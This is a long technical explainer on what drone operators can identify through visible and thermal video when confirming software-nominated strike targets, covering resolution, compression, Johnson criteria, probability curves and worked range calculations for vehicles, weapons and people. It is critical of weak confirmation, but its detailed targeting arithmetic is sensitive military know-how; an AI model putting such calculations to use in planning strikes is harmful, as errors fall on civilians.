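# What operators can identify through drone and infrared video: limits of resolution, compression and delay

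## How operators check a machine's target through a video feed

In video confirmation, a human operator checks on a screen an object that software has picked out for attack. The operator may be many kilometres from the object and often knows it only from a drone's video. The software's proposal is called a nomination, and the operator's decision that it is correct is called a confirmation. The operator can catch a mistake only if the wrong object looks different on the screen from the right one. Whether it does depends on the camera, the distance, the video link and the display, and engineers can estimate much of this before a mission.

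The practice is now routine in the war in Ukraine. In *Smart weapons*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 70 systems that use artificial intelligence or computer vision against enemy targets, and states that a human operator makes the final decision on each engagement. One of the ministry's programs, Avengers Labs, detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in the army's video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The 70% figure does not show how many of the targets it identifies are wrong, which is what the operator confirming them needs to know.

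The software on the Hornet, a US-made attack drone, highlights objects automatically, and an operator approves selected ones before the strike, according to the German newspaper Bild, as relayed by United24 Media. Okunev, who watched a Ukrainian crew in the summer of 2026, reports in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* that the operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle. The drone then locks on and steers itself to impact, even if the driver speeds up or swerves. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told The War Zone that modified drones of this kind reach targets up to 250 kilometres away, some of them over Starlink satellite links. The officer said the whole process could run without a human, but the unit's policy is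 to leave the decision to the operator.

How much the software contributes to each decision is less clear. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a reprint of a France 24 investigation, describes strike videos in which a red square appears around a truck before the drone dives. The manufacturer declined to explain the system to the journalists, and the Ukrainian army did not reply to them.

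### From the scene to the eye

Between the truck and the operator's judgement the picture passes through ten stages. Each can take something away.

| Stage | What it can remove |
|---|---|
| Scene | Darkness, foliage or similar objects nearby can hide the outline. |
| Air | Haze and scattered sunlight weaken the contrast between the object and its surroundings. |
| Lens | Diffraction and optical flaws blur fine detail. |
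| Detector | Each light-sensitive element averages everything in its small patch of the scene, and adds random noise. |
| Processing | Software that suppresses noise can wipe out faint texture with it. |
| Encoder | Compression discards detail so that the video fits the link's bit rate, the data it carries per second. |
| Radio link | Interference or a weak signal destroys or delays part of the data. |
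| Decoder | The receiving software freezes, smears or guesses the parts that did not arrive. |
| Screen | Glare and poor brightness settings hide small differences in shade. |
| Eye | Differences in shade below the eye's threshold go unseen. |

The US Army has researched the stages up to the detector, along with the screen and the eye, for decades. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004) describes a model of how well a soldier can identify a vehicle through a camera. It sorts the losses into blur, noise and lack of contrast, and adds the limits of human vision. Two series of tank pictures in the report show how blur and noise differ. In the first, the tank moves farther away while optical magnification keeps it the same size in the picture. No noise is visible, but the tank becomes hard to identify because the lens blurs the details and the magnification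 enlarges the blur along with the tank. In the second, a tank that was warm from driving has cooled and no longer stands out in an infrared picture. Turning up the camera's gain (its amplification) makes the tank visible again but also amplifies the detector's noise, which hides the tank in the last picture.

Poor light also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of an ordinary camera. In theory, the signal grows in proportion to the number of electrons that light releases in the detector, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. A quarter of the light therefore gives half the signal-to-noise ratio. This noise comes on top of any blur in the picture.

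### Pixels, cycles and field of view

A pixel is one point of the digital picture. In a simple camera, each pixel comes from one detector element that covers a fixed angle of the scene, so the area each pixel covers on the ground or a truck grows with distance. Engineers usually measure the detail visible on an object by the number of cycles an observer can resolve across it. A cycle is one light bar and one dark bar side by side, and it needs at least two pixels.

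Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give the example of a camera with 640 by 480 detector elements and a lens of 30-centimetre focal length. Each element covers 0.067 milliradians, or about 6.7 centimetres at a distance of one kilometre. If a truck 3 metres high is 3 kilometres away, each pixel covers 20 centimetres of it. The truck is therefore 15 pixels high, and the picture can hold at most 7.5 cycles across its height.

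Even that number overstates the camera's performance. The table below applies the report's calculated values to the truck. Contrast here means the difference in brightness between the light and dark bars, divided by the sum of their brightnesses.

| Width of each bar on the truck | Cycles across its height | Share of the contrast that survives lens, detector and screen | Contrast the bars need for an observer to see them |
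|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 2.5 | 65% | 0.4% |
| 30 cm | 5 | 17% | 2.7% |
| 20 cm | 7.5 | 2% | 42% |

The observer will see bars 60 centimetres wide even if they are almost the same shade. Bars at the pixel limit must differ strongly in shade to be visible, and few details on a real vehicle differ that much. An ordinary photograph that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs use as an example has an average contrast of 22%. A specification sheet that gives only the pixel count is therefore a poor guide to what an operator can make out. The values in the table also assume clear air and leave out compression and the radio link.

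The field of view is the angle that the whole picture covers. For this camera it is about 2.4 degrees by 1.8, or a strip 128 metres wide at 3 kilometres. A lens with a third of the focal length would show three times the width, but with only 5 pixels on the truck's height, so operators trade width against detail. In the Army's search experiments, observers scanned with a wide field of view and switched to a narrow one whenever something looked promising, typically three times before they found a target, even with a good camera and many targets. If a system shows its nominations in the wide view and does not let the operator zoom optically before confirming, the operator misses most of the detail that the camera could supply. Enlarging the picture on the screen does not add that detail, because it only makes the same pixels bigger.

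### Visible and thermal pictures

An ordinary camera records the sunlight, moonlight or lamplight that objects reflect. A thermal imager records the heat that objects give off, at infrared wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 microns, so it works in complete darkness. Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001), in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*, a history of the Army's models, explain that when thermal imagers arrived, engineers replaced brightness contrast with the temperature difference between the target and its background. The air between the target and the camera reduces the difference that reaches the camera.

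A vehicle with a hot engine and warm wheels can stand out in a thermal picture even when it is invisible to the naked eye, but this advantage depends on the surroundings. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show two pictures of the same hot target, in the same place and with the same contrast against its immediate background. The target is obvious in the first picture but hard to find in the second, where other objects are hot too. Such clutter can change the range at which observers find a target by a factor of four, more than almost any feature of the camera's design can.

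Finding a warm object is also easier than identifying it. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call thermal pictures very difficult for an untrained observer to interpret. Lettering, a painted emblem or the colour of a cab shows up in reflected light, but a thermal imager picks it up only if the paint is warmer or cooler than the surface around it or gives off heat differently. If the marking on the door distinguishes a military truck from a civilian one, a sharp thermal picture may be less useful than a mediocre visible-light one.

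### The image limit

Suppose a nominated truck is equally likely to be military or civilian, and the operator has only the picture to go on. The image limit is the highest accuracy that any observer could then reach, however skilled or careful. Statistics gives an exact formula for it.

Each kind of truck can produce many different pictures, depending on angle, light, distance and noise. Write P(x) for the probability that a military truck produces picture x, and Q(x) for the probability that a civilian truck does. The total variation distance between the two sets of pictures is

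D = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible pictures. D is 0 if the two trucks produce the same pictures equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same picture. The best possible accuracy is

½(1 + D).

The formula is not specific to cameras. *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012), a physics paper, states it for a black box that draws one sample from either of two sources.

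The proof is short. Any observer, human or machine, answers "military" for some pictures and "civilian" for the rest. Call the first group A. With equal odds, the observer's accuracy is half the probability that a military truck gives a picture in A, plus half the probability that a civilian truck gives a picture outside it:

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

P(A) − Q(A) cannot be larger than D, because D is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any group of pictures. *Optimal Sketching for Trace Estimation* (2021) uses the same step to prove the bound in a different setting. An observer reaches the limit by always naming the truck that produces the observed picture more often, a rule that also appears in *Adaptive detection of Rabi signals under composite hypotheses* (2026).

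As an example with invented numbers, suppose that at some distance 30 of every 100 military trucks appear on video with a boxy outline, 60 as a shapeless blob and 10 with a rounded outline. Of every 100 civilian trucks, 10 appear boxy, 60 as a blob and 30 rounded. The differences between the two sets of proportions are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so D is half of 0.4, or 0.2, and the limit is ½(1 + 0.2) = 60%. An operator does best by answering "military" for boxy outlines, "civilian" for rounded ones, and guessing at the blobs. That gives 60 right answers in 100, compared with 50 from tossing a coin. An operator may get lucky on a given day, but nobody can exceed 60% over many trucks. Looking at a blob for longer does not help, because both kinds of truck produce it equally often.

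Software that processes the picture after the camera can't raise the limit either. If a sharpening program could, an observer with the unsharpened picture could run the same program, follow the same rule and beat the limit for the unsharpened picture, which the proof rules out. Processing can, however, bring real people closer to the limit. In one of the experiments that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs report, boosting the fine detail in blurred pictures raised the probability of correct identification by about 0.2. Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras, has announced onboard software that clears noise and haze and raises resolution before it marks and tracks up to 16 objects, as InternetUA reported in *Новий штучний інтелект для дронів відстежує до 16 цілей без допомоги оператора* (2026). Such software may make a truck easier to look at, but it can't add evidence about the truck beyond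 what the camera recorded.

Recognition software on board the drone can work on the picture before compression, so the red square it draws may reflect detail that never reaches the operator. An operator who follows the square could therefore be right more often than the video alone would allow, but would only be repeating the machine's judgement, which confirmation is supposed to check.

A new picture taken closer to the truck does change the limit, because each pixel covers less of the truck and D normally rises. But if the system takes over after the "confirm" command, the sharpest views come after the operator has made the decision, in the last seconds before impact. France 24 gives the Hornet's speed at impact as 200 kilometres per hour, at which the last kilometre takes 18 seconds. The views from those seconds are useful only if the link holds and the operator can still call off the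 attack.

### Attention, trust and other information

Operators also make mistakes that are not caused by poor video. They get tired, look at the wrong part of the screen, or come to trust the software and approve whatever it marks. A member of the Hornet crew told Okunev about days that began at five in the morning and continued, launch after launch, until the crew reached its physical limits. People working in those conditions could easily miss something visible on the screen.

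Rest, training and a better procedure can bring an operator up to the limit set by the image, but not past it. If the limit is 60% and operators score 55%, these remedies can add at most five percentage points. Any further gain has to come from a longer lens, a closer approach or a better link. The engineering models do not fully account for the operator. Ratches and colleagues note that training, motivation and reward affect performance, and that the Army never built them into its model.

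Nobody can list every picture that a truck might produce, so D for a real system is unknown, but tests on people give a lower bound. If observers who have only the picture are right 80% of the time when both answers are equally likely, the best possible accuracy must be at least 80% and D at least 0.6. A low score is harder to interpret, because the picture may lack the information or the observers may have missed it.

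Operators may also know things that the picture does not show, from a radio report, an intercepted message or an hour of earlier observation. The formula above does not cover this information. The Azov officer told The War Zone that intelligence staff give the crews priorities, such as a type of vehicle with a certain cargo, and described a strike in which one drone watched the target while another hit it.

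The value of this information depends on whether it concerns the particular truck. If the operator in the three-outline example learns that nine in ten trucks on the road are military, then of 1,000 trucks, 900 are military and 100 are civilian. A rounded outline is the best sign of a civilian truck, but 90 military trucks and only 30 civilian ones produce it, so "military" is still the better guess. The operator would achieve the highest accuracy, 90%, by confirming every nomination without looking, but would then approve an attack on all 100 civilian trucks. A second drone that has followed one truck from an army depot gives evidence about that particular truck, but only if the operator can be sure that it is the one under the cursor.

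## Stating what the operator must tell apart

An image limit applies to a specific choice between objects. For the two kinds of truck, the limit was 60% because most trucks of both kinds looked alike at that distance. If the only civilian vehicles on the road were buses, an operator using the same camera might make almost no mistakes. Anyone judging a system therefore has to list what engineers call confusers, the wrong objects that could end up under the operator's cursor.

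People often ask analysts at what range a given sensor can identify a Russian T-72 tank, a question Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call "only partly formulated". In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used T-72s, while Egypt, an American ally, owned both Russian T-62s and American-built M60s. A T-62, unlike an M60, looks much like a T-72, so an American crew using the same sight could tell an Iraqi T-72 from an Egyptian M60 at a greater distance than from an Egyptian T-62.

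The effect also appears in the Army's experiments, in which trained observers identified twelve tracked military vehicles from degraded pictures. The researchers then removed three vehicles that resembled others in the set: the T-62, the older T-55 and the American M109 howitzer. V50, the amount of detail observers need for a 50% success rate after a correction for guessing, fell from 23.3 to 20.0. At equal contrast, observers could then identify the vehicles with the same camera from about a sixth farther away, although the remaining nine looked the same as before.

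A V50 describes a whole set of vehicles, because it is based on the average over all observers and all vehicles. Such a set usually mixes easy choices with hard ones. For example, an armoured personnel carrier looks more like a tank than like a truck. The average can therefore hide poor performance on one vehicle. If operators always name four kinds of truck correctly but are right about an ambulance only half the time, their average is 90% when all five vehicles are equally common.

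### Detection, recognition and identification

Sensor engineers grade an observer's success at three main levels, which date from John Johnson's work for the US Army in the 1950s. Detection means noticing that something of military interest is there. Recognition means naming its class, such as tank or truck. Identification means naming the exact type, such as T-72.

None of the three levels matches what an operator must know to decide whether to strike. Under the Army's scoring, an observer who mistakes a T-72 for a Sheridan, an American light tank, has still recognised it correctly, despite taking an enemy tank for a friendly one. Calling the T-72 a T-62 counts as a failure to identify it, even if the enemy uses both and the mistake doesn't affect the decision.

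The words also change meaning between models and uses. According to *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, a Sandia National Laboratories review (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), the US Army's 1990 model, ACQUIRE, has an additional level, classification, for telling classes of vehicle apart, and reserves "recognition" for finer distinctions within a class. In maritime use, according to FLIR's *Target Recognition and Classification*, detection needs only a hot spot on the monitor, even a single pixel, and recognition means telling a boat from an island. FLIR avoids the word "identification" for people because a thermal camera cannot establish who somebody is. A buyer who reads "recognition range: 4 km" therefore needs to know what the observers had to tell apart.

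Soldiers use "positive identification" in a different sense, to mean establishing with a stated degree of certainty that a target is lawful. The type of vehicle is only one piece of evidence for that. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so an operator in that war can name the tank correctly and still attack the wrong army. A pickup truck may carry a mortar crew or a family, and even a perfect picture of its bodywork does not show who is inside.

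Sanders and Currin (1991), in *Human recognition of infrared images II*, tested choices closer to the military one. They showed trained observers simulated infrared pictures of NATO and Warsaw Pact armoured vehicles, and treated sorting friend from foe as a separate task from naming the vehicle. They analysed the answers both as percentages and with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a tendency to favour one answer. The difference matters for confirmation because an operator who calls every vehicle an enemy would get full marks on a test that showed only enemy vehicles.

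In *Urban vehicle cycle criteria for identification*, Devitt, Hixson and colleagues (2005) measured how much detail observers need to tell apart twelve vehicles in thermal images, including an ambulance, a police sedan, a pickup and a Humvee. That set is closer to what a drone operator sees than a set of twelve tanks. But an ambulance with a distinctive body is easier to identify than an ordinary van with a red cross on its side, because only the cross distinguishes that van from the same model without one.

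### Clutter

Clutter can cause a fourfold change in the range at which observers find a target. It also raises the amount of detail they need to detect the target. For a vehicle in a thermal image, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give a V50 of 2 in low clutter and 4.6 in moderate clutter.

Older studies found similar effects. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, Schmieder and Weathersby found in 1983 that observers needed 0.5 cycles across a target for a 50% chance of detecting it in low clutter and 2.5 cycles in high clutter. In 1998, Mazz sorted pictures by eye into four levels of clutter and obtained values from 1.3 to 2.5 cycles. False detections became more frequent as clutter increased. But how busy a scene looks does not reliably predict how hard it is to find a target. In a 1970 experiment by Erickson and Hemingway, about 20% more observers found vehicles among foliage than on plain sand.

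Software that marks targets spares the operator most of the search, but it can also mark clutter. If it puts a box around a burnt-out truck or a warm generator, that object becomes a confuser, which the operator has to tell apart from a real target. The detection range in a brochure is a poor guide to whether the operator can do this. In the Army's search experiments, a target counted as detected in the wide view if observers confirmed it in the narrow one. The level of detail needed for detection is therefore very low, and Vollmerhausen and Jacobs warn that it comes with a high rate of false alarms. Confirmation is supposed to remove those false alarms.

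### People and what they carry

Telling a fighter from a civilian usually depends on smaller details than telling two tanks apart. For *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments* (2010), Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues filmed seven male actors who took turns playing nine kinds of person, drawn from three groups defined by the US Marine Corps.

| Group | Kinds of person | What the actors carried |
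|---|---|---|
| Friendly forces | US soldier, US marine, Eastern European or Asian soldier | Rifle or anti-tank launcher |
| Combatants | Urban insurgent, rural insurgent, hostile militia | AK-47 rifle or RPG launcher |
| Non-combatants | Local inhabitant, contract labourer, reporter | Broom, walking stick, shovel, stack of pipes, microphone boom or camera |

Many of the props resembled each other in shape and in the way the actors held them. The labourer carried pipes on his shoulder, as the insurgent carried his launcher, and the reporter held a microphone boom where others held a rifle. The friendly Eastern European or Asian soldier had the same AK-47 and RPG as the insurgents, so only his clothing and other equipment could distinguish him from them.

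Each actor walked around a small square for ten seconds, which showed him from all sides. The researchers blurred the videos by different amounts and asked observers, most of them serving military personnel, which of the nine kinds they saw. The observers had first scored at least 95% on clear videos of a different actor. They saw each video only once but had unlimited time to answer. In a second version of the test, they saw a still picture of the actor's front or left side for as long as they wanted. These are the resulting V50 values. A higher value means that observers needed more detail.

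| Camera | Video, day | Video, night | Still, day | Still, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, long-wave | 16 | 24 | 63 | 56 |
| Thermal, mid-wave | 17 | 23 | not tested | not tested |
| Short-wave infrared (mostly reflected light) | 11 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Visible light | 12 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Image intensifier (amplified night light) | not tested | 11 | not tested | not tested |

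The thermal pictures taken at night had contrast outside the range where the Army's model is valid. With an adjusted measure of contrast, the two night values for thermal video fall to 18 and 16, close to the daytime values.

The gap between video and stills is much larger. By day, observers using the long-wave thermal camera needed about four times as much detail in a still as in video. This is partly because a still shows only one angle, and a body can hide a rifle from one side. Movement probably helps too. According to *Identification of human activities in a thermal system* (2011), a moving figure stands out from noise that would mask a still one. An operator who freezes the video to confirm an identification loses both advantages.

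The values also show how close a drone must come. Boettcher and colleagues give a person a size of 0.75 metres. If observers using a particular camera can identify tracked vehicles, with a size of 3 metres and a V50 of 20, half the time at 3 kilometres, they could use the same camera to choose among the nine kinds of person at about 940 metres with daytime thermal video and about 240 metres with stills, assuming equal contrast and clear air.

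Even at those distances half the answers are wrong. Some errors are harmless, such as taking a US soldier for a US marine. Boettcher and colleagues do not report which kinds the observers confused with which, so we don't know how often observers took non-combatants for combatants. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly across the other eight kinds, observers would have called nearly one non-combatant in five a combatant. The true figure could well be higher for a man with pipes on his shoulder and lower for a man with a broom.

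The test was easier than a real confirmation in some ways, because it showed one person at a time in an open field and every combatant carried a weapon. Real fighters may put their weapons down, and in many countries civilians own rifles. The test was harder in that the observers had to choose one of the nine kinds, whereas an operator can decline to confirm.

Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, redefined the three levels for the weapon alone. Detection means seeing that a person is carrying something, recognition means telling a weapon from civilian equipment and roughly judging the weapon's range, and identification means naming the object, such as an AK-47 or a shovel. Seventeen observers viewed infrared footage, filmed at four distances, of a person holding an object in front of the chest, and chose which of 13 objects it was. From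 the results Adomeit derived a provisional standard object with a critical size of 24 centimetres and a temperature difference of 1 degree. It takes 2.5 cycles across the 24 centimetres to detect the object, 3.5 to recognise it and 5 to identify it.

Telling a weapon from a tool therefore takes at least seven pixels across 24 centimetres, or one pixel for every 3.4 centimetres. The Army's example camera, whose pixels each cover 6.7 centimetres at one kilometre, achieves this up to about 510 metres away. Naming the object takes ten pixels across the same 24 centimetres, which the camera achieves up to about 360 metres away. Both distances are optimistic, because the lens, detector and screen remove nearly all the contrast at the pixel limit. Adomeit also notes that the pixel values need refining for other viewing angles, other ways of carrying the object, and movement.

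Objects that fit in one hand are harder still. Moyer, Hixson and colleagues photographed twelve of them, ranging from innocuous to potentially lethal, from twelve angles in visible light and two thermal bands (*Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*, 2006). They blurred the pictures to measure how much detail observers needed, then checked the resulting range predictions with a second set of pictures that simulated greater distances. Krapels, Driggers and colleagues also used twelve objects, including a mobile phone and a hand grenade (*Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery*, 2005). A person may hold either in a closed fist, leaving only part of its outline visible.

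### What thermal pictures lose and what they add

Thermal images can fail to show markings on vehicles and on people, including uniform patterns and the coloured armbands that soldiers in Ukraine wear to show which side they are on. A marking such as the charity's logo on the World Central Kitchen cars that Israeli drones struck in Gaza in April 2024 may give no protection at night.

In work by O'Connor from 2003, summarised by Sjaardema and colleagues, observers needed 7.5 cycles to identify vehicles in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. O'Connor suggested that lost details such as paint colour explained the difference. In a 2008 study of small boats, observers needed 4.0 cycles in visible light but only 2.8 in mid-wave infrared. The visible pictures of the boats were in shades of grey, so neither camera showed colour, which fits O'Connor's explanation but doesn't prove it. Thermal cameras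 are therefore not always worse for identification. They do worst when the right and wrong objects differ mainly in paint or cloth.

In *Perceptual Ability with Real-World Nighttime Scenes*, Essock, Sinai and colleagues (1999) similarly found that night pictures held enough information for people to sort what they saw into categories. But how well people told apart members of the same category depended on the type of picture.

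Thermal pictures also supply evidence that visible ones lack. Heat helps operators tell a working vehicle from a wreck or a decoy, or a person from a bush, but it does little to help them tell an army truck from a bread van that has driven just as far. Operators also don't necessarily learn more from a more conspicuous figure. In the nine-person experiment, preliminary results showed no change in the observers' scores when the researchers lowered the contrast of the long-wave thermal pictures taken at night.

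### A worked task statement

A task statement lists each target, the objects it could be mistaken for, and the features that separate them. In a 1996 study that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, O'Kane, Biederman and Cooper found that observers' success depended more on whether they could detect these critical features than on range, target size or the clarity of the air. O'Connor's observers found tanks harder to identify without telltale equipment such as fuel drums.

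The statement should also include the direction of view. Leachtenauer noted in 2001 that the share of observers who identified the same aircraft correctly could vary by as much as 60% with the viewing angle. A red cross on a van's door can't be seen in video taken from directly overhead.

A drone unit might, for example, have orders to attack military trucks and armed fighters on a road that civilians also use. Its camera points down at an angle, so the operator sees the roof and one side of each vehicle. The sizes below are rounded assumptions, and a real statement would need measurements of the vehicles and weapons in the area.

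| Target | Confuser | Distinguishing feature | Size of the feature | Visible in a thermal picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck with a canvas cover | Civilian truck with a rigid box body | Ridges where hoops support the canvas | 50 cm apart | Often |
| Military van | Ambulance built on the same van | Red cross on the roof | 1 m across, with arms 33 cm wide | Rarely |
| Fighter with an AK-47 | Labourer with a shovel | Curved magazine under the rifle | 20 cm long, 7 cm wide | Only if it is warmer or cooler than what is behind it |
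| Fighter with an RPG on the shoulder | Labourer with pipes on the shoulder | Warhead wider than the tube | 9 cm wide, on a 4 cm tube | Only if it is warmer or cooler than what is behind it |
| Army truck carrying ammunition | Truck of the same model carrying food | None on the outside | None | No |

The red cross on the ambulance is the largest feature in the table, and a daylight camera could show it from far away. At night, the operator may be unable to tell the ambulance from the military van, however close the drone comes. Identifying the rifle and the launcher requires the finest detail, so they determine how close the drone must fly before the operator can confirm a person as a target.

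No camera can distinguish the two trucks in the last row, so the operator needs other evidence about the load. The statement should also allow the answer "cannot tell" for every pair, since the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

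## Calculating the detail on a target with the Johnson criteria

A task statement gives the sizes of the targets and of the features that distinguish them. To convert these sizes into distances, engineers usually start from the Johnson criteria, which John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's laboratories in Fort Belvoir, Virginia, presented in October 1958. The criteria state how many cycles an observer must be able to resolve across a target to detect, recognise or identify it. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, who proposed a replacement in 2004, wrote then that almost everyone still used the criteria to predict range.

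### Johnson's experiments

In the 1950s the Army was developing image intensifiers and needed to predict how far soldiers could see with them. Testing every device on every vehicle from every side would have taken too long, so Johnson looked for a simple pattern to use in place of the vehicles.

In 1957 and 1958, Johnson had observers look through image intensifiers at scale models of military targets. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991), a study for the US Air Force, describes how he moved a target away until the observer could barely detect it. He then placed a chart of light and dark bars in the same view, with the same contrast as the target, and made the bars finer until the observer could barely make them out. The number of bar pairs that fitted across the target's smallest dimension was the number of cycles needed for detection. He repeated this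 for orientation (seeing which way the target faces), recognition and identification.

| Target, seen from the side | Detection | Orientation | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.9 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| M48 tank | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Stalin tank | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Centurion tank | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Half-track | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Jeep | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
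| Command car | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Standing soldier | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| 105 mm howitzer | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| **Average, in cycles** | **1.0 ± 0.25** | **1.4 ± 0.35** | **4.0 ± 0.8** | **6.4 ± 1.5** |

With these averages, an engineer could measure a new device with a bar chart in the laboratory and calculate how far away observers would recognise a tank through it, without having to show them one. Donohue puts the largest deviation from the averages at about 25%, but detecting a soldier took 50% more cycles than average.

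Johnson did not define the four levels, describe the observers or publish the individual measurements, so nobody can work out how reliable his averages are. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, the averages were a rough guide that nobody at first expected to be used outside the Army's night-vision branch.

In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Walter Lawson, extended the method to thermal imagers. They redefined each figure as the number of cycles at which observers succeed half the time, which engineers write as N50. They lowered the figure for recognition from 4.0 to 3.0 and warned readers not to treat the values as rigid.

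The later ACQUIRE model sets N50 at 0.75 cycles for detection, 1.5 for classification, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. It also replaces the smallest dimension, across which Johnson counted cycles, with the square root of the target's visible area, which is larger for any long or tall object. For a camera that is equally sharp horizontally and vertically, both changes lengthen the predicted range.

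### Lucky guesses

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs point out that the historical N50 values include correct guesses by observers who couldn't make out the target. Suppose observers have to say whether each vehicle is a tank, a truck or an armoured personnel carrier. If they recognise a quarter of the vehicles and guess at the rest, a third of their guesses will be right, which adds another quarter and brings their score to 50%.

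Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculate that reaching 50% in this test without lucky guesses takes 1.79 times as many cycles, or 5.4 instead of 3. With twelve possible answers, luck matters less and the factor is 1.1.

When there are only two possible answers, such as "military" and "civilian", observers can score 50% by guessing. Yet the historical N50 for telling wheeled vehicles from tracked ones is 1 to 2 cycles.

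### From cycles to distance

This example uses a thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 10-degree field of view, pointed at a person 0.5 metres wide. Ratches and colleagues explain that the Army used height as the critical dimension for vehicles but width for people, because people are narrower than they are tall. The calculation has four steps.

1. Ten degrees is 174.5 milliradians, so each pixel covers 174.5 / 640 = 0.273 milliradians, or 27.3 centimetres at a distance of one kilometre.
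2. A cycle needs two pixels, or 0.545 milliradians. The camera can therefore show at most 1.83 cycles per milliradian.
3. At a distance of R kilometres, the person covers 0.5 / R milliradians. The number of cycles across the body is N = 1.83 × 0.5 / R = 0.917 / R.
4. Setting N equal to N50 gives the distance for 50% success: R = 0.917 / N50.

Johnson's averages put the limit for detection at about 917 metres, for recognition at 229 metres and for identification at 143 metres. At those distances, the person is 2, 8 and about 13 pixels wide.

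These distances assume that observers can see bars as fine as the pixels allow, which requires strong contrast. Ratches and colleagues describe the full method for a thermal imager, in which engineers look up the finest bars that an observer can see at the temperature difference that reaches the camera. Engineers measure these limits in the laboratory by showing observers four warm bars through the camera and cooling the bars until they disappear.

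At a contrast of 1.1%, the example camera of Vollmerhausen and Jacobs resolves 53% of the cycles that its pixels allow. If the camera with the 10-degree view lost detail in the same proportion, it could detect a person at up to 489 metres instead of 917, and identify one at up to 76 metres instead of 143.

The averages may also be unreliable for people, because eight of Johnson's nine targets were vehicles or artillery. His values for the ninth, a standing soldier, give ranges of 611 metres for detection, 241 for recognition and 115 for identification. These ranges are based on only one human target, and because Johnson did not define identification, it is unclear what observers had to report about the soldier to identify him.

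Nothing suggests that they had to tell a fighter from a civilian. By Adomeit's provisional standard for handheld objects, observers using this camera could tell a weapon from a tool only within about 126 metres, and name the object only within 88 metres. An operator could therefore "identify" a person at 143 metres by the Johnson averages, but be unable to tell whether that person was holding a rifle or a shovel.

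### The probability curve

A 50% success rate is too low for most decisions about a strike. Engineers estimate the success rate at other distances with the formula

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), where r = N / N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7r.

P is the probability of success, N the number of cycles on the target, and r the ratio of the available cycles to those needed for 50% success. When r is 1, P is ½ whatever the value of E. With twice the cycles needed for 50% success, r is 2 and E is 4.1. Since 2 to the power of 4.1 is about 17.1, P is 17.1 / 18.1, or about 95%. With half the cycles needed for 50% success, P is 11%.

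The number of cycles is inversely proportional to distance, so an operator who wants twice as many must halve the distance or double the focal length of the lens. For the camera and the person in the example, Johnson's averages give these results:

| Cycles compared with N50 | Success rate | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 11% | 1,833 m | 458 m | 286 m |
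| 0.75 times | 28% | 1,222 m | 306 m | 191 m |
| Equal | 50% | 917 m | 229 m | 143 m |
| 1.5 times | 82% | 611 m | 153 m | 95 m |
| 1.75 times | 90% | 524 m | 131 m | 82 m |
| 2 times | 95% | 458 m | 115 m | 72 m |

At 458 metres, an operator will almost certainly notice the person but has only an 11% chance of recognising what the object is. A system can therefore be very good at detecting objects that its operator usually cannot recognise.

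The percentages are less exact than they look. According to Ratches and colleagues, the Army drew the original curve by hand through results from field exercises, then used it for every level, moving it along the scale according to N50. Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, notes that other published versions replace E with a constant, either 1.73 or 3.73. With 3.73, a 90% success rate requires 1.8 times N50, close to the 1.75 in the table. With 1.73, it requires 3.56 times N50, and the operator would have to be within 40 metres of the person, instead of 82, to identify them nine times out of ten.

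The curve also describes an average over many observers. In the tests that Leachtenauer analysed, the share of correct answers differed between observers by as much as 25 percentage points, for example from 40% to 65%. The formula therefore estimates how well a typical trained group performs. It does not give the limit set by the image or predict how well an individual operator will do.

### Manufacturers' range claims

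A manufacturer can produce a range claim from this arithmetic without testing the camera on people. For the same 640-pixel camera, the calculated range depends heavily on the assumptions. The distances are for 50% success, except in the last row.

| Target and assumptions | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 3 m high, Johnson's averages | 5,500 m | 1,375 m | 859 m |
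| Person with a size of 0.75 m, ACQUIRE values | 1,833 m | 458 m | 229 m |
| Person 0.5 m wide, Johnson's averages | 917 m | 229 m | 143 m |
| Person 0.5 m wide, Johnson's figures for the soldier | 611 m | 241 m | 115 m |
| Person 0.5 m wide, Johnson's averages, 90% success | 524 m | 131 m | 82 m |

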